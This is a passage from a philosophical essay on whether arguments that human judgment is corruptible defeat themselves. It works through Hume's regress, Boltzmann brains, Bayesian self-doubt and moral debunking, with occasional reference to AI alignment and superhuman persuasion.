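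Plantinga, who accuses naturalists of defeating themselves, doesn't think that beliefs undermined by a doubt are restored when the doubt defeats itself. Machuca reports that Andrew Moon holds a related view, that an argument can defeat itself and still defeat the beliefs it was aimed at. Plantinga would get out of the loop by giving up the belief that started it, which he takes to be naturalism. A critic of human judgment can get out more easily, because the loop starts only when the critic moves from "some inputs corrupt people" to "everything people think is corrupt". The critic can withdraw that step and keep all of the evidence about cults and frauds.

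Machuca examines a simpler argument that threatens everybody, naturalist or not:

1. Natural selection shaped the ways in which people form beliefs.
2. Natural selection favors only what helps creatures survive and reproduce.
3. False beliefs can help with this as much as true ones.
4. So nobody is justified in believing that the ways in which people form beliefs are reliable.

This seems to defeat itself, because people used the faculties in question to discover evolution and to draw the conclusion. Machuca answers, much as Sextus would, that the sceptic is showing people who trust reason what happens when they apply their own standards rigorously, not trying to establish line 4. If the result is incoherent, the fault may lie with human reason and not with the sceptic.

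Many philosophers would reject line 3 because they think true beliefs usually help more than false ones. They could then argue instead that human faculties are reliable, but the argument would be circular because they would rely on those faculties to make it. Machuca thinks that anyone who reflects on evolution may therefore have to choose between a self-defeating argument and a circular one.

Some epistemologists defend circular arguments of this kind. William Alston holds that a person can be justified in believing what she sees without first showing that her eyes are reliable, so she can use what she has seen to build up a record of their success. But Alston admits he has shown only that, if sight is reliable, this record can establish that fact. Michael Bergmann thinks that whether circular support is acceptable depends on whether the person already has doubts. It does no harm to someone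 who has never doubted her senses and is merely curious about how she came to trust them. But if a sceptical argument has made her doubt her senses, evidence from them can't reassure her. A reader who takes the corruptibility argument seriously is likewise already in doubt, so an argument that human judgment is sound because people have judged it to be sound won't help.

Machuca suspects that philosophers accept this circularity mainly because the alternative is scepticism. He replies that nobody has to adopt the less objectionable of two objectionable views. He suspends judgment himself, although he won't say that this is the objectively correct response.

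His evolutionary argument gives weaker grounds for doubt than it might appear to. In line 3 he claims that false beliefs can be as useful as true ones, but he doesn't estimate how often they are. Without that estimate, the argument describes how human faculties might have turned out badly but gives little evidence that they did.

### Reasoning one's way out

Most of the philosophers discussed so far end by suspending judgment. Rinard, in *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, argues that self-defeat can take a person further, to rejecting scepticism. She targets traditional scepticism about the external world, which holds that nobody knows or has good reason to believe that the world is as it appears, because everything would seem the same to a bodiless brain in a vat fed with deceptive experiences.

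Rinard argues that anyone who accepts this has to go further. Suppose the brain has existed for only a minute and came with false memories. A person's apparent memories fit this story as well as they fit a real past, so by the same reasoning nobody has good reason to believe much about the past. Long arguments depend on memory, because by the last step a person no longer has all the earlier steps in mind and only seems to remember going through them. So the sceptic must also hold that nobody should believe the conclusion of a long argument, including the one that led the sceptic to this view.

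The sceptic now holds a belief and also believes that holding it is irrational. Rinard illustrates the problem with an investor, Randall, who decides that his evidence doesn't support the belief that the stock market will return at least 8 percent a year. Randall believes it anyway and puts his retirement savings into the market. If he is irrational, the sceptic is irrational for the same reason.

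So far Rinard has shown only that nobody should accept scepticism, which leaves room for suspending judgment about it. She tries to rule that out too. Someone who suspends judgment about scepticism also has to suspend judgment about long arguments. If he believes that suspending judgment is rational, his belief rests on a long argument, which is the kind he has to suspend judgment about. If he has no view about whether it is rational, he holds a position that he can't endorse and no longer knows why he adopted it. If he then saw his own hand, he would have no reason to resist believing that it was there. Rinard adds that rationality always leaves at least one attitude open, since otherwise it couldn't guide anyone. With belief and suspension excluded, a rational person must believe that scepticism is false. She doesn't expect this person to go round in Plantinga's loop, because someone who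 has followed the sceptic's premises to their end knows where they lead and can decline to accept them again.

In *The False Hope of Self-Undermining Arguments against Skepticism*, Janvid (2025) raises four objections to Rinard's argument that scepticism undermines itself. He disputes a step in the long chain from scepticism about the external world to scepticism about complex reasoning, and he distinguishes being rational from being justified. He also objects that Rinard never shows what is wrong with the sceptic's arguments, so they remain as threatening as before. Finally, he argues that if scepticism does undermine itself, a Pyrrhonist can use that to support suspending judgment.

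Rinard grants that she doesn't say which of the sceptic's premises is false, which she regards as a separate task. Her argument concerns what it is rational to believe, but a claim can be true even if nobody could rationally believe it. A man might be so deranged that none of his beliefs is rational. He couldn't rationally believe this about himself, since he would then have a rational belief, but it could still be true. Satta's *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism* also relies on this difference between truth and rational belief. He says that a sceptic may care more about having accurate beliefs than about being rational, if there is no reason to think that being rational makes beliefs more accurate. A sceptic may also treat suspending judgment as the default. Many sceptics deny only that people have knowledge. They allow that people have justified beliefs, including ones based on memory,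 so they can still trust long arguments.

Dixon (2022), in *The insignificance of philosophical skepticism*, gives a different argument against scepticism. The sceptic says that you don't know you have hands, because you can't rule out being a handless brain in a vat. Dixon replies that, by the same standard, you can't rule out that your senses are reliable and you do know you have hands. So you don't know that you lack this knowledge. But if the sceptic's argument is any good, it puts you in a position to know that you lack it, which is a contradiction. The sceptic can avoid the contradiction only by conceding that nobody can know or adequately justify the argument's premises and conclusion. Dixon concludes that the argument then gives no support to scepticism and doesn't even call ordinary beliefs into question.

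### Candace's drug

Suppose Rinard is right, and her method also works against the claim that all human judgment is corrupt. A rational person would then have to believe that some human judgment is not corrupt, which Dai already believed. That belief is much weaker than the view that powerful AI can safely follow human judgment without safeguards.

The evidence also differs. Rinard and Dixon discuss a bare possibility, since nobody has found a thinking brain in a vat and the sceptic doesn't claim that any exist. The corruptibility argument starts from people who did join cults and give their savings to swindlers. That puts it closer to Silva's case, in which the evidence of unreliability remains after the argument built on it fails. Janvid's complaint about Rinard therefore applies more strongly to the self-defeat reply, because someone who makes that reply has left that evidence unanswered.

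Rinard's paper contains a better model for the corruptibility argument than the brain in the vat. Candace works carefully through a long argument and accepts its conclusion, but by then she has forgotten the steps. She then learns that she is under the influence of a drug that often causes false memories. Rinard says that Candace should suspend judgment about both the conclusion and whether she ever went through the argument. The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that people may normally trust their memories without checking them, but by Rinard's account even he would agree that they may not when they have positive reason for doubt. Rinard says that she is answering only people who became sceptics through the traditional philosophical arguments, a group that doesn't include Candace.

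Candace needs to know how often the drug causes false memories, which kinds of memory it affects, and whether she took enough of it to matter. Hearing that total scepticism about memory defeats itself would not help her with any of these questions. People who want to know how far to trust human judgment need similar facts about the inputs that corrupt it, including whether they have been exposed to any themselves.

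## How far doubt about one's own reasoning spreads

Candace could not decide what to believe until she knew how often the drug caused false memories. Anyone who accepts that some inputs corrupt human judgment similarly needs to know how often they do, and even a rough number would help. The self-defeat reply depends on the assumption that a doubt about human judgment applies in full to the judgment behind the corruptibility argument. To check this, we can use probabilities to work out how much of a doubt about one belief carries over to another. Probabilities range from 0, for something certainly false, to 1, for something certainly true.

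### Hume's regress

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that this kind of doubt has no limit. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he starts with arithmetic, whose rules are certain but which people sometimes misapply. A woman who has added up a long column of figures should therefore be only as sure of the total as her past record allows. Her estimate of that record is another judgment that may be wrong, and Hume says she is rationally obliged to allow for this too, then for errors in that allowance, and so on forever. Each new doubt lowers her confidence in the total, and Hume concluded that reason, left to itself, would end in "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

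Hume kept his own beliefs. People go on believing things, and he took this to show that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reason. But if the regress is sound, a defender of human judgment cannot use it against Dai's argument, because it discredits every other argument too, including the self-defeat reply.

Some symbols help here. Call the woman's total judgment 0, her check on it judgment 1, her check on that check judgment 2, and so on. P(n) is the probability that judgment n is right. Let a be the chance that a judgment is right if the check on it is right, and b the chance that it is right if the check on it is wrong. Adding the two cases gives

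P(n) = a × P(n+1) + b × (1 − P(n+1))

which simplifies to

P(n) = b + (a − b) × P(n+1).

Suppose that a, the chance that a total is right if the check on it was right, is 0.95, and that b, the chance that it is right if the check was wrong, is 0. Each further check then multiplies the woman's confidence by 0.95. Ten checks multiply it by 0.60 and fifty by 0.08, so her belief shrinks towards nothing, as Hume said. But b is not 0 for ordinary sums, because a person can add a column correctly and then check it badly. Suppose instead that b is 0.2, and treat the last check in the chain as certainly right. Her confidence is then 0.95 with one check, 0.91 with two and 0.88 with three. As she adds more, it approaches b / (1 − a + b), which is 0.8.

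Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, trace the trouble with Hume's argument to this missing term. (The title is the philosopher David Stove's verdict on the argument.) Many readers, including Quine, took Hume to be multiplying the chance that the check is right by the chance that, if it is, the total is right too. That leaves out the cases in which the check is wrong and the total is right anyway. Quine objected that an endless product of fractions need not come to zero, because the fractions might approach 1 quickly enough. Peijnenburg and Atkinson think he missed the larger mistake of using a product where the probability calculus requires a sum. With the correct formula, the probability of the original belief generally settles at some positive value. In one of their examples it falls from 0.9 to 5/6, and in another it rises to 3/5.

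In their analysis, the influence of remote doubts does fade to nothing. When b is 0.2, the woman's confidence in the total should be 0.81 if she learns for certain that her tenth check was right, and 0.75 if she learns for certain that it was wrong. A complete failure ten levels up therefore makes a difference of only six percentage points, and a failure fifty levels up would make almost none.

Hume's conclusion can still hold in some cases. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, points out that Hume measured evidence by subtracting the unfavorable instances from the favorable ones. On that scale, 0 means having no view either way, which is 0.5 on the modern scale. The formula above settles at 0.5 whenever a and b add up to 1, meaning that the judgment is as likely to be wrong when a check is bad as it is to be right when a check is good. With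 a at 0.95 and b at 0.05, for example, ten checks lower the original belief to 0.67, and fifty lower it almost exactly to 0.5.

That would be odd for arithmetic, but a cult recruit is in roughly that position. Her trust in the leader is her check on everything he has taught her, and if that trust is misplaced, most of what he taught her is probably false. So the spread of doubt depends heavily on b, which measures how well a judgment holds up when the check on it fails. A critic of human judgment who has read about cults, knows a former member and has watched a relative lose money to a swindler can be wrong about any one of these and still have the other two as evidence.

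### Whether a doubt has to lower confidence

Hume also assumed that every doubt about one's reasoning lowers one's confidence. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, reply that someone who reasoned badly may have been too cautious as easily as too confident. In their first case, a woman is 0.9 confident of something and then becomes only 0.8 sure that she reasoned well. She thinks that if she reasoned badly, her confidence should have been 0.6. Her new confidence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.84. In the second case, she starts at 0.8 and is 0.7 sure that she reasoned well, but she thinks that any mistake would have made her too cautious and that her confidence should then have been 0.95. Doubting her reasoning therefore raises her confidence to about 0.85.

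Roush and colleagues argue that Hume would undermine his own argument by saying that a doubt must at least weaken whatever it is about. The woman's second thoughts lowered her confidence in the total. If she then doubts those second thoughts, that weakens them, and she regains some confidence in the total. Her confidence could end up anywhere, depending on the sizes of the doubts, which logic alone can't determine. They depend on her track record and similar evidence. A person with no idea which way she tends to err has no reason to change her confidence at all.

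Suppose a defender of the self-defeat reply persuades Dai that human reasoning about superhuman persuaders is unreliable. Dai may have overestimated or underestimated the danger. To make him less worried, the defender still needs a reason to think that people who speculate about such things tend to exaggerate. The ease with which frightening stories spread might be one, but the defender would have to show that they spread among the people who assessed this argument.

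Millican's more basic objection is that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep checking. If you will lose $1,000 for getting a quadratic equation wrong and somebody offers you insurance, it makes sense to look up your record. If you have solved 95 percent of such equations correctly, the insurance is worth $50. Millican says you should then ask how well you estimate your own reliability only if you have some evidence, such as a record of your earlier estimates. If that record showed that you succeed 90 percent of the time when you estimate 95, you would pay up to $100, but you would still give the same answer to the equation. It is very hard to think of a realistic case that calls for a fourth level of checking, and Millican doubts that a check at that level would change anything more than one level below it.

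He adds that the regress conflicts with its own starting point, because Hume begins by consulting people's record of success and failure but ends by telling someone with an excellent record to believe nothing. Millican suspects that Hume came to see the problem, because the argument is missing from his *Enquiry* of 1748, where he used far more examples.

If Millican is right, once people have made a sensible allowance for human error, the objection "but a human mind judged that too" gives them no reason for further doubt. It does give them a reason if it comes with new information, such as evidence that people who check arguments of this kind usually miss the mistakes.

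### Theories that discredit their own evidence

Some theories do supply new information of that kind about the evidence for them. The most discussed example comes from cosmology. Random motion very occasionally brings scattered particles together into something orderly, and in a universe that lasts long enough it could assemble a working brain with false memories of a life on Earth. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that the orderly world around us might be a chance fluctuation.

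Carroll (2017) explains in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that Boltzmann brains, observers formed by random fluctuations, become a problem if the universe lasts much longer than 10 to the power of 10^66 years and keeps fluctuating. The leading model of the universe arguably has both features. Nearly all the observers who ever have your exact experiences would then be Boltzmann brains, and it seems to follow that you are probably one. Looking at the sky again would not rule this out. A chance arrangement of light should vanish in a moment, but most of the observers who remember looking twice and finding everything still there would also be fluctuations, and that memory would have formed by chance along with them.

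Anyone who accepts this conclusion loses the evidence for it. Everything a Boltzmann brain seems to know about physics got into its head by accident, so it has no reason to believe in the theory that predicts Boltzmann brains. Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable", meaning they can't be both true and justifiably believed. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) contains a similar objection, that physicists infer the laws of motion by trusting their records of the past and then use those laws to conclude that the records are wrong.

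Carroll proposes giving these theories a probability of zero, or very nearly zero, before looking at any evidence, though he admits that one of them could be true. A defender could likewise refuse to consider the claim that all human judgment is corrupt. This might be sensible, but it would not be evidence that the claim is false.

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, doubts that there is any instability. He imagines that you swallow a pill from what you think is a bottle of aspirin, then read on the label that it is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. If you have taken the drug, you can't trust the label, but if you haven't, you can trust it, and then it seems that you have taken the drug.

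Elga shows that the right conclusion depends on what you believed beforehand. Suppose you were certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that no other drug could affect your sight. You would then never see those words without having taken Labelscramble, so you should conclude that you took it. You can reach this conclusion without trusting your reading of the label, because you only need to know that you were much more likely to have this experience with the drug than without it. But suppose many other things could have gone wrong, such as a printing error or failing eyesight, and each was equally likely to make you see those words. You should then conclude that something is wrong without settling on any one explanation.

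In Elga's last version, the drug Labelscramble makes people see a hundred random characters, which are almost always gibberish, while a mislabelled bottle always carries the description of a real drug. You have read a clear description, so you almost certainly haven't taken Labelscramble, but you still have strong evidence that something is wrong.

In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Don Page (2017) treats the cosmological problem much like this last version. He agrees that the theories are unstable, but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning can rule them out without Carroll's special rule. Bayesian reasoning combines how probable each hypothesis was to begin with, called its prior probability, with how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. A Boltzmann brain could have any experience at all, but nearly all of those experiences would be jumbled. Your experience is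 orderly, which is far more probable if you are an ordinary human being.

In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) use the same comparison to defend a different conclusion. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 100 that she is a Boltzmann brain. To reach even odds, she would need evidence a hundred times more probable for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary person. Orderly experience is less probable for a Boltzmann brain, so it lowers the odds that she is one. Dogramaci and Schoenfield think she can therefore believe that the universe contains vast numbers of Boltzmann brains and remain confident that she isn't one. This requires them to reject the rule that you should regard yourself as a random pick from everyone who shares your experience.

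Starting probabilities matter a great deal here. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that people with no initial preference for some explanations over others would have to conclude that they were probably Boltzmann brains, even in a universe that had none. But people with a suitable preference would still make ordinary inferences if they knew that their universe was full of Boltzmann brains. The problem remains open enough that McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, use it as a test case in a dispute about whether an external world exists.

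### What the records are evidence of

Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, distinguishes two kinds of evidence for a theory. Primary evidence supports the theory directly, as telescope measurements might. Proximal evidence is a person's evidence that those measurements came out as they did. It consists largely of records and other people's testimony, since few people who believe in distant galaxies, for example, have measured one themselves.

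The distinction shows why a theory that discredits its own records gets little support from them. Write T for the theory, E for the records and H for the hypothesis that the records are roughly accurate. P(T | E) means the probability of T given E. If T is true, H is almost certainly false, so T can't be much more probable than the falsehood of H. More exactly,

P(T | E) ≤ P(not-H | E) / P(not-H | T and E).

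Suppose the records have a 1 percent chance of being badly wrong, but would have a 99 percent chance if the theory were true. The theory's probability is then at most 0.01 / 0.99, or about 1 percent, however strongly the records seem to support it.

This depends on the records still being unlikely to be wrong after you have seen them. According to Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Wallace infers that they are from the assumption that large-scale deception is improbable to begin with. Pittard objects that this doesn't follow. Suppose the chance that you would see these records and they would be false was one in a million, and the chance that you would see them and they would be true was one in ten million. Once you have seen them, they are ten times more likely to be false than true.

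He gives the example of collecting a hundred coins from shops, sofas and fountains, tossing them while alone in the woods, and seeing every one land tails. Fair coins would all land the same way about once in 6 × 10^29 attempts. You might reasonably decide that you are dreaming or that someone is interfering with your senses, though you would normally give these ideas almost no credence.

Pittard thinks the same could happen in cosmology. If the apparent evidence for Boltzmann brains became as strong as the evidence that there are many galaxies, the best explanation might be that a conspiracy, a simulation or a very realistic dream has misled you about what scientists have found. He grants that the present evidence is much too weak for this. He also considers whether such a conclusion would defeat itself, since a person in a dream might be reasoning badly too. He answers that many of these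 scenarios affect what people see and remember without impairing their reasoning. Someone can doubt that she ever read the articles reporting the evidence and still trust the inference that led her to doubt it.

A critic of human judgment also depends on proximal evidence. Most people who accept the corruptibility argument have read about cults and frauds but have never infiltrated one. Most of the accounts they rely on can still be trustworthy if human judgment is only partly corruptible, though total corruption would discredit them all.

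### Ten reports of failure

An example with invented numbers shows how the evidence can favor partial corruptibility over both extremes. Suppose ten people independently report whether human beings pass or fail a certain test of reasoning, and all ten report failure. The last column gives the probability of that result.

| Hypothesis | One report of failure | Ten reports of failure |
|---|---|---|
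| People fail the test, and reporters are 90 percent accurate | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| All human judgment is random, including the reporters' | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| People pass the test, and reporters are 90 percent accurate | 0.1 | 0.0000000001 |

The first hypothesis is that people are bad at the test and fairly good at reporting how others did. The ten reports are about 350 times more probable under this hypothesis than under the second, and more than three billion times more probable than under the third. Someone who began by thinking the three equally likely should end up more than 99 percent confident in the first.

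If all judgment were random, people would presumably fail the test, so the reports of failure would be true. The reports are still evidence against the random hypothesis, because ten people guessing would rarely all agree. With eight reports of failure and two of success, the evidence would favor the first hypothesis over the random one by only about four to one. With seven and three, it would favor the random hypothesis by two to one, although a hypothesis on which reporters are right 70 percent of the time would fit better than either.

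A sceptic could object that if all judgment is random, so is the reader's impression that there are ten reports and that they agree. But a random mind would seldom have such an orderly impression, for the reason Page gives about Boltzmann brains. The sceptic could also reject the arithmetic. An argument from probability can't answer that, but someone who rejects arithmetic can't use it to argue for total corruption either.

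### When the reporters share a bias

The calculation assumes that the reporters make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that people pass the test, but that all ten reporters marked it with the same faulty answer key and would have reported failure whatever happened. Ten reports of failure then have a probability of 1, compared with 0.35 under accurate reporting, so they favor the shared bias by almost three to one. The only reason to reject that explanation would be a low prior probability, meaning that such a bias seemed unlikely before anyone reported anything.

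If accurate reporting seemed ten times as likely as the faulty key at the start, it is still about 3.5 times as likely after ten reports of failure. Each further report of failure lowers that ratio. After twenty-two reports, all of failure, the faulty key is more probable, because people who are right nine times out of ten should sometimes disagree.

A different kind of evidence can help, such as having the reporters mark a test that people are known to pass, or bringing in a marker with a different answer key. But such evidence may be impossible to get for a bias that every human shares. Shah remarks that adversarial examples tend to fool different models alike, which means that several judges can agree without being independent.

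This gives the defender a better objection than the self-defeat reply. Perhaps everyone who finds the corruptibility argument convincing is drawn to gloomy conclusions about humanity. If so, their agreement is very weak evidence for the argument, because they would agree just as firmly if it were bad. But anyone can invent a bias to explain any agreement. If ten people had reported that human beings reason well, a critic could have attributed their agreement to vanity. An invented bias fits the evidence because its inventor chose it to fit, so the defender needs independent reason to think that this one is real and common among the people in question.

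### An argument that you are gullible

A doubt about human reasoning would weaken itself if learning of a weakness in your reasoning should always make you less confident of everything you believe. Roush and colleagues discuss such a rule, which the philosopher John Vickers considered and rejected. Suppose you are 0.7 confident that your reason is weak. Under the rule, your confidence in this claim, assuming your reason is weak, should be less than 0.7. But your confidence in any claim, assuming it is true, has to be 1, so the rule can't apply to the belief that your reason is weak. Roush and colleagues conclude that a doubt has to concern a particular piece of reasoning, and that its effect on a belief depends on how a mistake in that reasoning would bear on the belief.

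Doubt of this sort can strengthen itself. Suppose a woman thinks she is as likely to be gullible as not, and then hears an argument that she is gullible. The argument convinces gullible people with probability 0.9 and other people with probability 0.2. Before she heard it, the probability that she was gullible and would be convinced was 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. The probability that she was not gullible and would be convinced was 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. If the argument convinces her, the probability that she is gullible rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.11.

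She may then realize that a gullible person shouldn't trust an argument merely because it convinces her. But she doesn't need the argument to be good, because her evidence is that it convinced her. A worthless argument with the same effect on people would have been equally good evidence. Similarly, the person in Elga's first version can conclude that he has taken Labelscramble without trusting what he reads.

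She does need to take the two figures from a source that her gullibility hasn't distorted, such as a record of who has fallen for the argument before. Suppose she isn't sure of them, and thinks there is an even chance that the argument convinces any given person, gullible or not, with probability 0.9. The probability that it convinces someone who isn't gullible then averages 0.55, and the probability that she is gullible comes to 0.62. Her uncertainty about the figures has made her less suspicious of herself, but she should still be more suspicious than she was at the start. These figures don't settle whether she should also stop listening to persuasive people, which is a question about policy.

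Dai's argument might convince sensible people too, so it isn't a test of gullibility like this one. If it convinces them as often as it convinces gullible people, a reader who accepts it learns nothing about how gullible she is. If she does discover that she is easily persuaded, she has more reason to believe that arguments can mislead people, since they have probably misled her. But she also has less reason to believe anything she accepts only because somebody argued for it well, which for most readers will include Dai's forecast of what a superhuman persuader could do.

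## Calling values corrupted when the standard is itself a value

To record who has been misled by an argument, someone has to know which of its hearers ended up wrong. This is often easy to find out for beliefs about facts. An investor who believed in a swindler's profits can test that belief by asking for his money back. But suppose a charming employer gradually brings a man to care more about winning than about his old friends. The man may have no false beliefs. Calling him a victim requires judging that friendship matters more than winning, which is a value judgment that other influences have shaped too.

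The self-defeat reply therefore has a version about values alone. The critic says that some inputs make people's values worse, but she can judge this only by her own values, and by her own account inputs can corrupt those too.

### Whether values can be wrong by their own standard

This difficulty underlies the question a participant put to Dai in 2018. An image classifier is wrong when its label doesn't match what is in the photograph, but how can a value system be misaligned with itself? It might fail to match an objective morality, if one exists, but the participant said that we should then probably align AI with that morality rather than with anybody's values.

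Dai had no formal answer, but he thought it would be wrong to treat people's random responses as what they really value when a situation falls outside the small range where their responses make sense. The participant replied that every basic value is arbitrary, since a value held for a further reason isn't basic. The participant also asked what would make a person's ranking of two utterly alien situations wrong if that person's values did rank them at random.

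Dai answered that values people learn in childhood about familiar situations, or that have a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than values somebody has because a cosmic ray hit their brain. Random extrapolations seemed to him more like the values caused by the cosmic ray. He also suggested that values apply to people's mental models of the world, not directly to the world. Many ineffective charities might succeed by fooling the part of the brain that estimates how much good an action does. He thought philosophical reasoning might show how to extend the values that make sense, or whether there is an objective morality.

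The charity example is the easiest to defend. The donor wants to help people and is wrong about what helps. Anyone can check this by finding out what the charity has achieved, judged by the donor's own aim. The cosmic ray example is less convincing, because a ray that happened to make a cruel man kind would not have corrupted him. A value's strange origin may be a reason to suspect it, but doesn't make it worse. By Dai's own account, philosophical reasoning can itself be a corrupting input.

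Another participant offered a dilemma. If our values go wrong on some inputs and we can never identify those inputs, the problem is hopeless. If we can identify them, as people do when they call social media addictive, then our complete values include that disapproval and never went wrong. But a person can foresee a change in his values and still undergo it. A man may know in January that a month in a casino would change what he cares about, and after spending that month there, no longer mind.

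Christiano's phrase for the standard, "our endorsed idealizations", suggests another answer. An idealization describes the conditions under which a person's judgments count as the standard, such as more information, more time and no manipulation. A person's current values may then conflict with the values she herself would hold under better conditions, but someone still has to decide which conditions are better.

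### Rini's regress

Dale and Saad borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery is an undercutting defeater, like the out-of-date timetable, but you can still look up whether baobabs are native to Australia. If the pill had made you think that promises don't matter, you couldn't settle the question with a reference book.

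A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how it came about. It is selective if it targets only some moral judgments, as the claim of partial corruptibility does when a critic applies it to values. A selective argument needs a premise about what causes the judgments, which psychologists can investigate, and a premise that this cause has nothing to do with moral truth. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, use the example of racial bias. If researchers found that unconscious associations with race affect how blameworthy people think a defendant is, this would discredit those judgments only because race by itself has no bearing on blame. Hardly anyone would dispute this second premise, but it isn't an experimental finding.

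The philosopher Regina Rini argues that premises of this sort start a regress. Yeo (2020), in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, sets out her argument and replies to it. Rini compares the debunker to someone testing whether a cat can track spiders. The tester must be able to tell spiders from dust balls to see which the cat pounces on. Similarly, a debunker who tests whether a psychological process tracks moral truth must rely on moral judgments. If these resemble the judgments she is attacking, she has reason to doubt them too. She must then examine their causes and decide whether those causes track moral truth, which takes more moral judgments, and so on. Unless the regress stops, Rini says, the debunker never reaches her conclusion.

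Hume's regress about arithmetic looked much the same, and the reply was that more remote doubts have less and less effect. But to work out how quickly the effect shrinks, people need to know how often a judgment is right when the check on it is wrong. They can estimate this for sums from a record of past mistakes, but any such record for moral judgments depends on other moral judgments.

### The Loop case

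Yeo tests Rini's argument on an experiment reported in *Putting the Trolley in Order* (Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2011). The experiment used an imaginary case that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can press a button to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In Thomson's version, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still kill the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. Thomson used the case to question the doctrine of double effect, which holds in part that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

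Some participants judged the Loop case before any other. Some first read Standard, where the side track doesn't loop back, and others first read Push, where the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. People who had just read Push were less willing to approve of pressing the button in Loop than people who had just read Standard. Liao and colleagues concluded that intuitions about the case are doubtful evidence. Yeo reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

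1. The process behind people's judgments about Loop gives different answers depending on what they read beforehand, and this isn't because they learned something from it.
2. A process like that does not track moral truth.
3. So people's judgments about Loop are poor evidence.

The words about learning matter because Push might draw a reader's attention to something important that the two cases share. Yeo assumes that researchers can rule this out. Rini objects to line 2. She thinks people accept it only because they have considered particular acts and refused to say, for example, that an act is wrong when they read about it first but permissible when they read about it second. Those refusals are moral judgments, and may be no more reliable than the judgments about Loop.

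### How a debunker can stop the regress

Yeo replies that the debunker needs to know much less than Rini thinks. Suppose one box contains a spider and another contains a dust ball. Over many trials, a cat pounces on each box half the time. You can conclude that the cat is bad at tracking spiders without knowing which box contains the spider. You only have to know that the contents of the boxes stay where they are. Similarly, a debunker doesn't have to know whether it is right to press the button, only that the answer doesn't change with the order in which people read the cases.

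Yeo thinks the principle that the order in which we consider cases makes no moral difference may be part of our concept of morality, not a generalization from particular judgments. It would follow from the broader principle that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Rini replies that some truths might depend on order, since certain pairs of statements about what would have happened seem true in one order and not in the other. Yeo answers that perhaps only our judgments about such statements change, and finds it hard to imagine that truths about chess depend on the order in which an observer encounters them.

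The way people treat counterexamples supports Yeo here. Someone who believes that only pleasure is valuable tends to become less sure after hearing about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would supply pleasant experiences in place of a real life. But when people find that a moral judgment changes with the order of presentation, they throw the judgment out rather than weigh it against the principle that order is irrelevant.

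Even if a debunker had to start from particular moral judgments, she could choose ones unlike those she is attacking. For example, she could ask whether the rightness of keeping a promise could depend on whether she reads about it first or second. She could also choose judgments that have already passed the relevant test, such as those about Push, which another experiment found do not shift with order. Rini might demand proof that these judgments have no other flaws. Yeo thinks this asks too much, because evidence of a specific fault is a reason to look for that fault in other judgments, while the possibility of some unknown fault is a problem for everyone.

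Some debunkers don't need a moral premise about the judgments they debunk. Yeo cites Elizabeth O'Neill's argument against relying on sympathy, which is that people attribute less pain to members of other groups than to their own, and feel sympathy for robots. If this makes moral judgments based on sympathy unreliable, the error is about who is in pain, which is a question of fact. Dai's example of ineffective charities is similar.

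Yeo also argues that the regress would only weaken the debunking argument, even if nothing stopped it. Let D be how strongly line 2 counts against the judgments about Loop, S how far doubt about those judgments spreads to the ones that support line 2, and B how much support line 2 gets from them. Each lies between 0 and 1. If people's justification for line 2 rises by 0.1, the doubt that this creates reduces it again by

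0.1 × D × S × B.

If D is 0.5, S is 0.7 and B is 1, the reduction is 0.035, which leaves a gain of 0.065. Yeo applies the effect only once. But the reduction also restores some trust in the judgments about Loop, and therefore in line 2. If we keep applying the effect, the gain settles at 0.1 / 1.35, or about 0.074. If D, S and B all equal 1, the gain disappears on one round and returns on the next, forever. This is Plantinga's loop again, and it occurs only when trust in the judgments under attack and trust in the judgments behind the attack rise and fall together completely.

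I think Yeo's reply succeeds for the Loop case, but it defends only the claim that people's judgments are unreliable, which is weaker than the claim that they are corrupted. The boxes show that the cat is bad at its job, but not where the spider is. Likewise, the experiment doesn't show whether reading Push first makes people's judgment of Loop worse or better. Kumar and May make this point about a study in which judges granted parole less often before meals. Hunger may have made the judges too harsh, or food may have made them too lenient. A critic who says that flattery or power corrupts people has to say which of their judgments was better.

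### How much confidence to give up

In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo works out how much a person's confidence should fall when she learns where a moral intuition came from. Suppose she starts with 0.5 confidence in a moral claim and then has the intuition that it is true. She thinks she would have this intuition with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. Her confidence should rise to 0.9.

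She might then learn that her intuition was a matter of luck, and that she had only a 0.5 chance of having it even if the claim was true. This lowers her confidence to 0.25 / 0.30, or 0.83. Or she might learn that she had a 0.5 chance of having the intuition even if the claim was false, which lowers her confidence to 0.45 / 0.70, or 0.64. Each discovery changes one of her figures by 0.4, but the second lowers her confidence more. If the intuition was equally likely whether the claim was true or false, it is worthless as evidence, and her confidence returns to 0.5.

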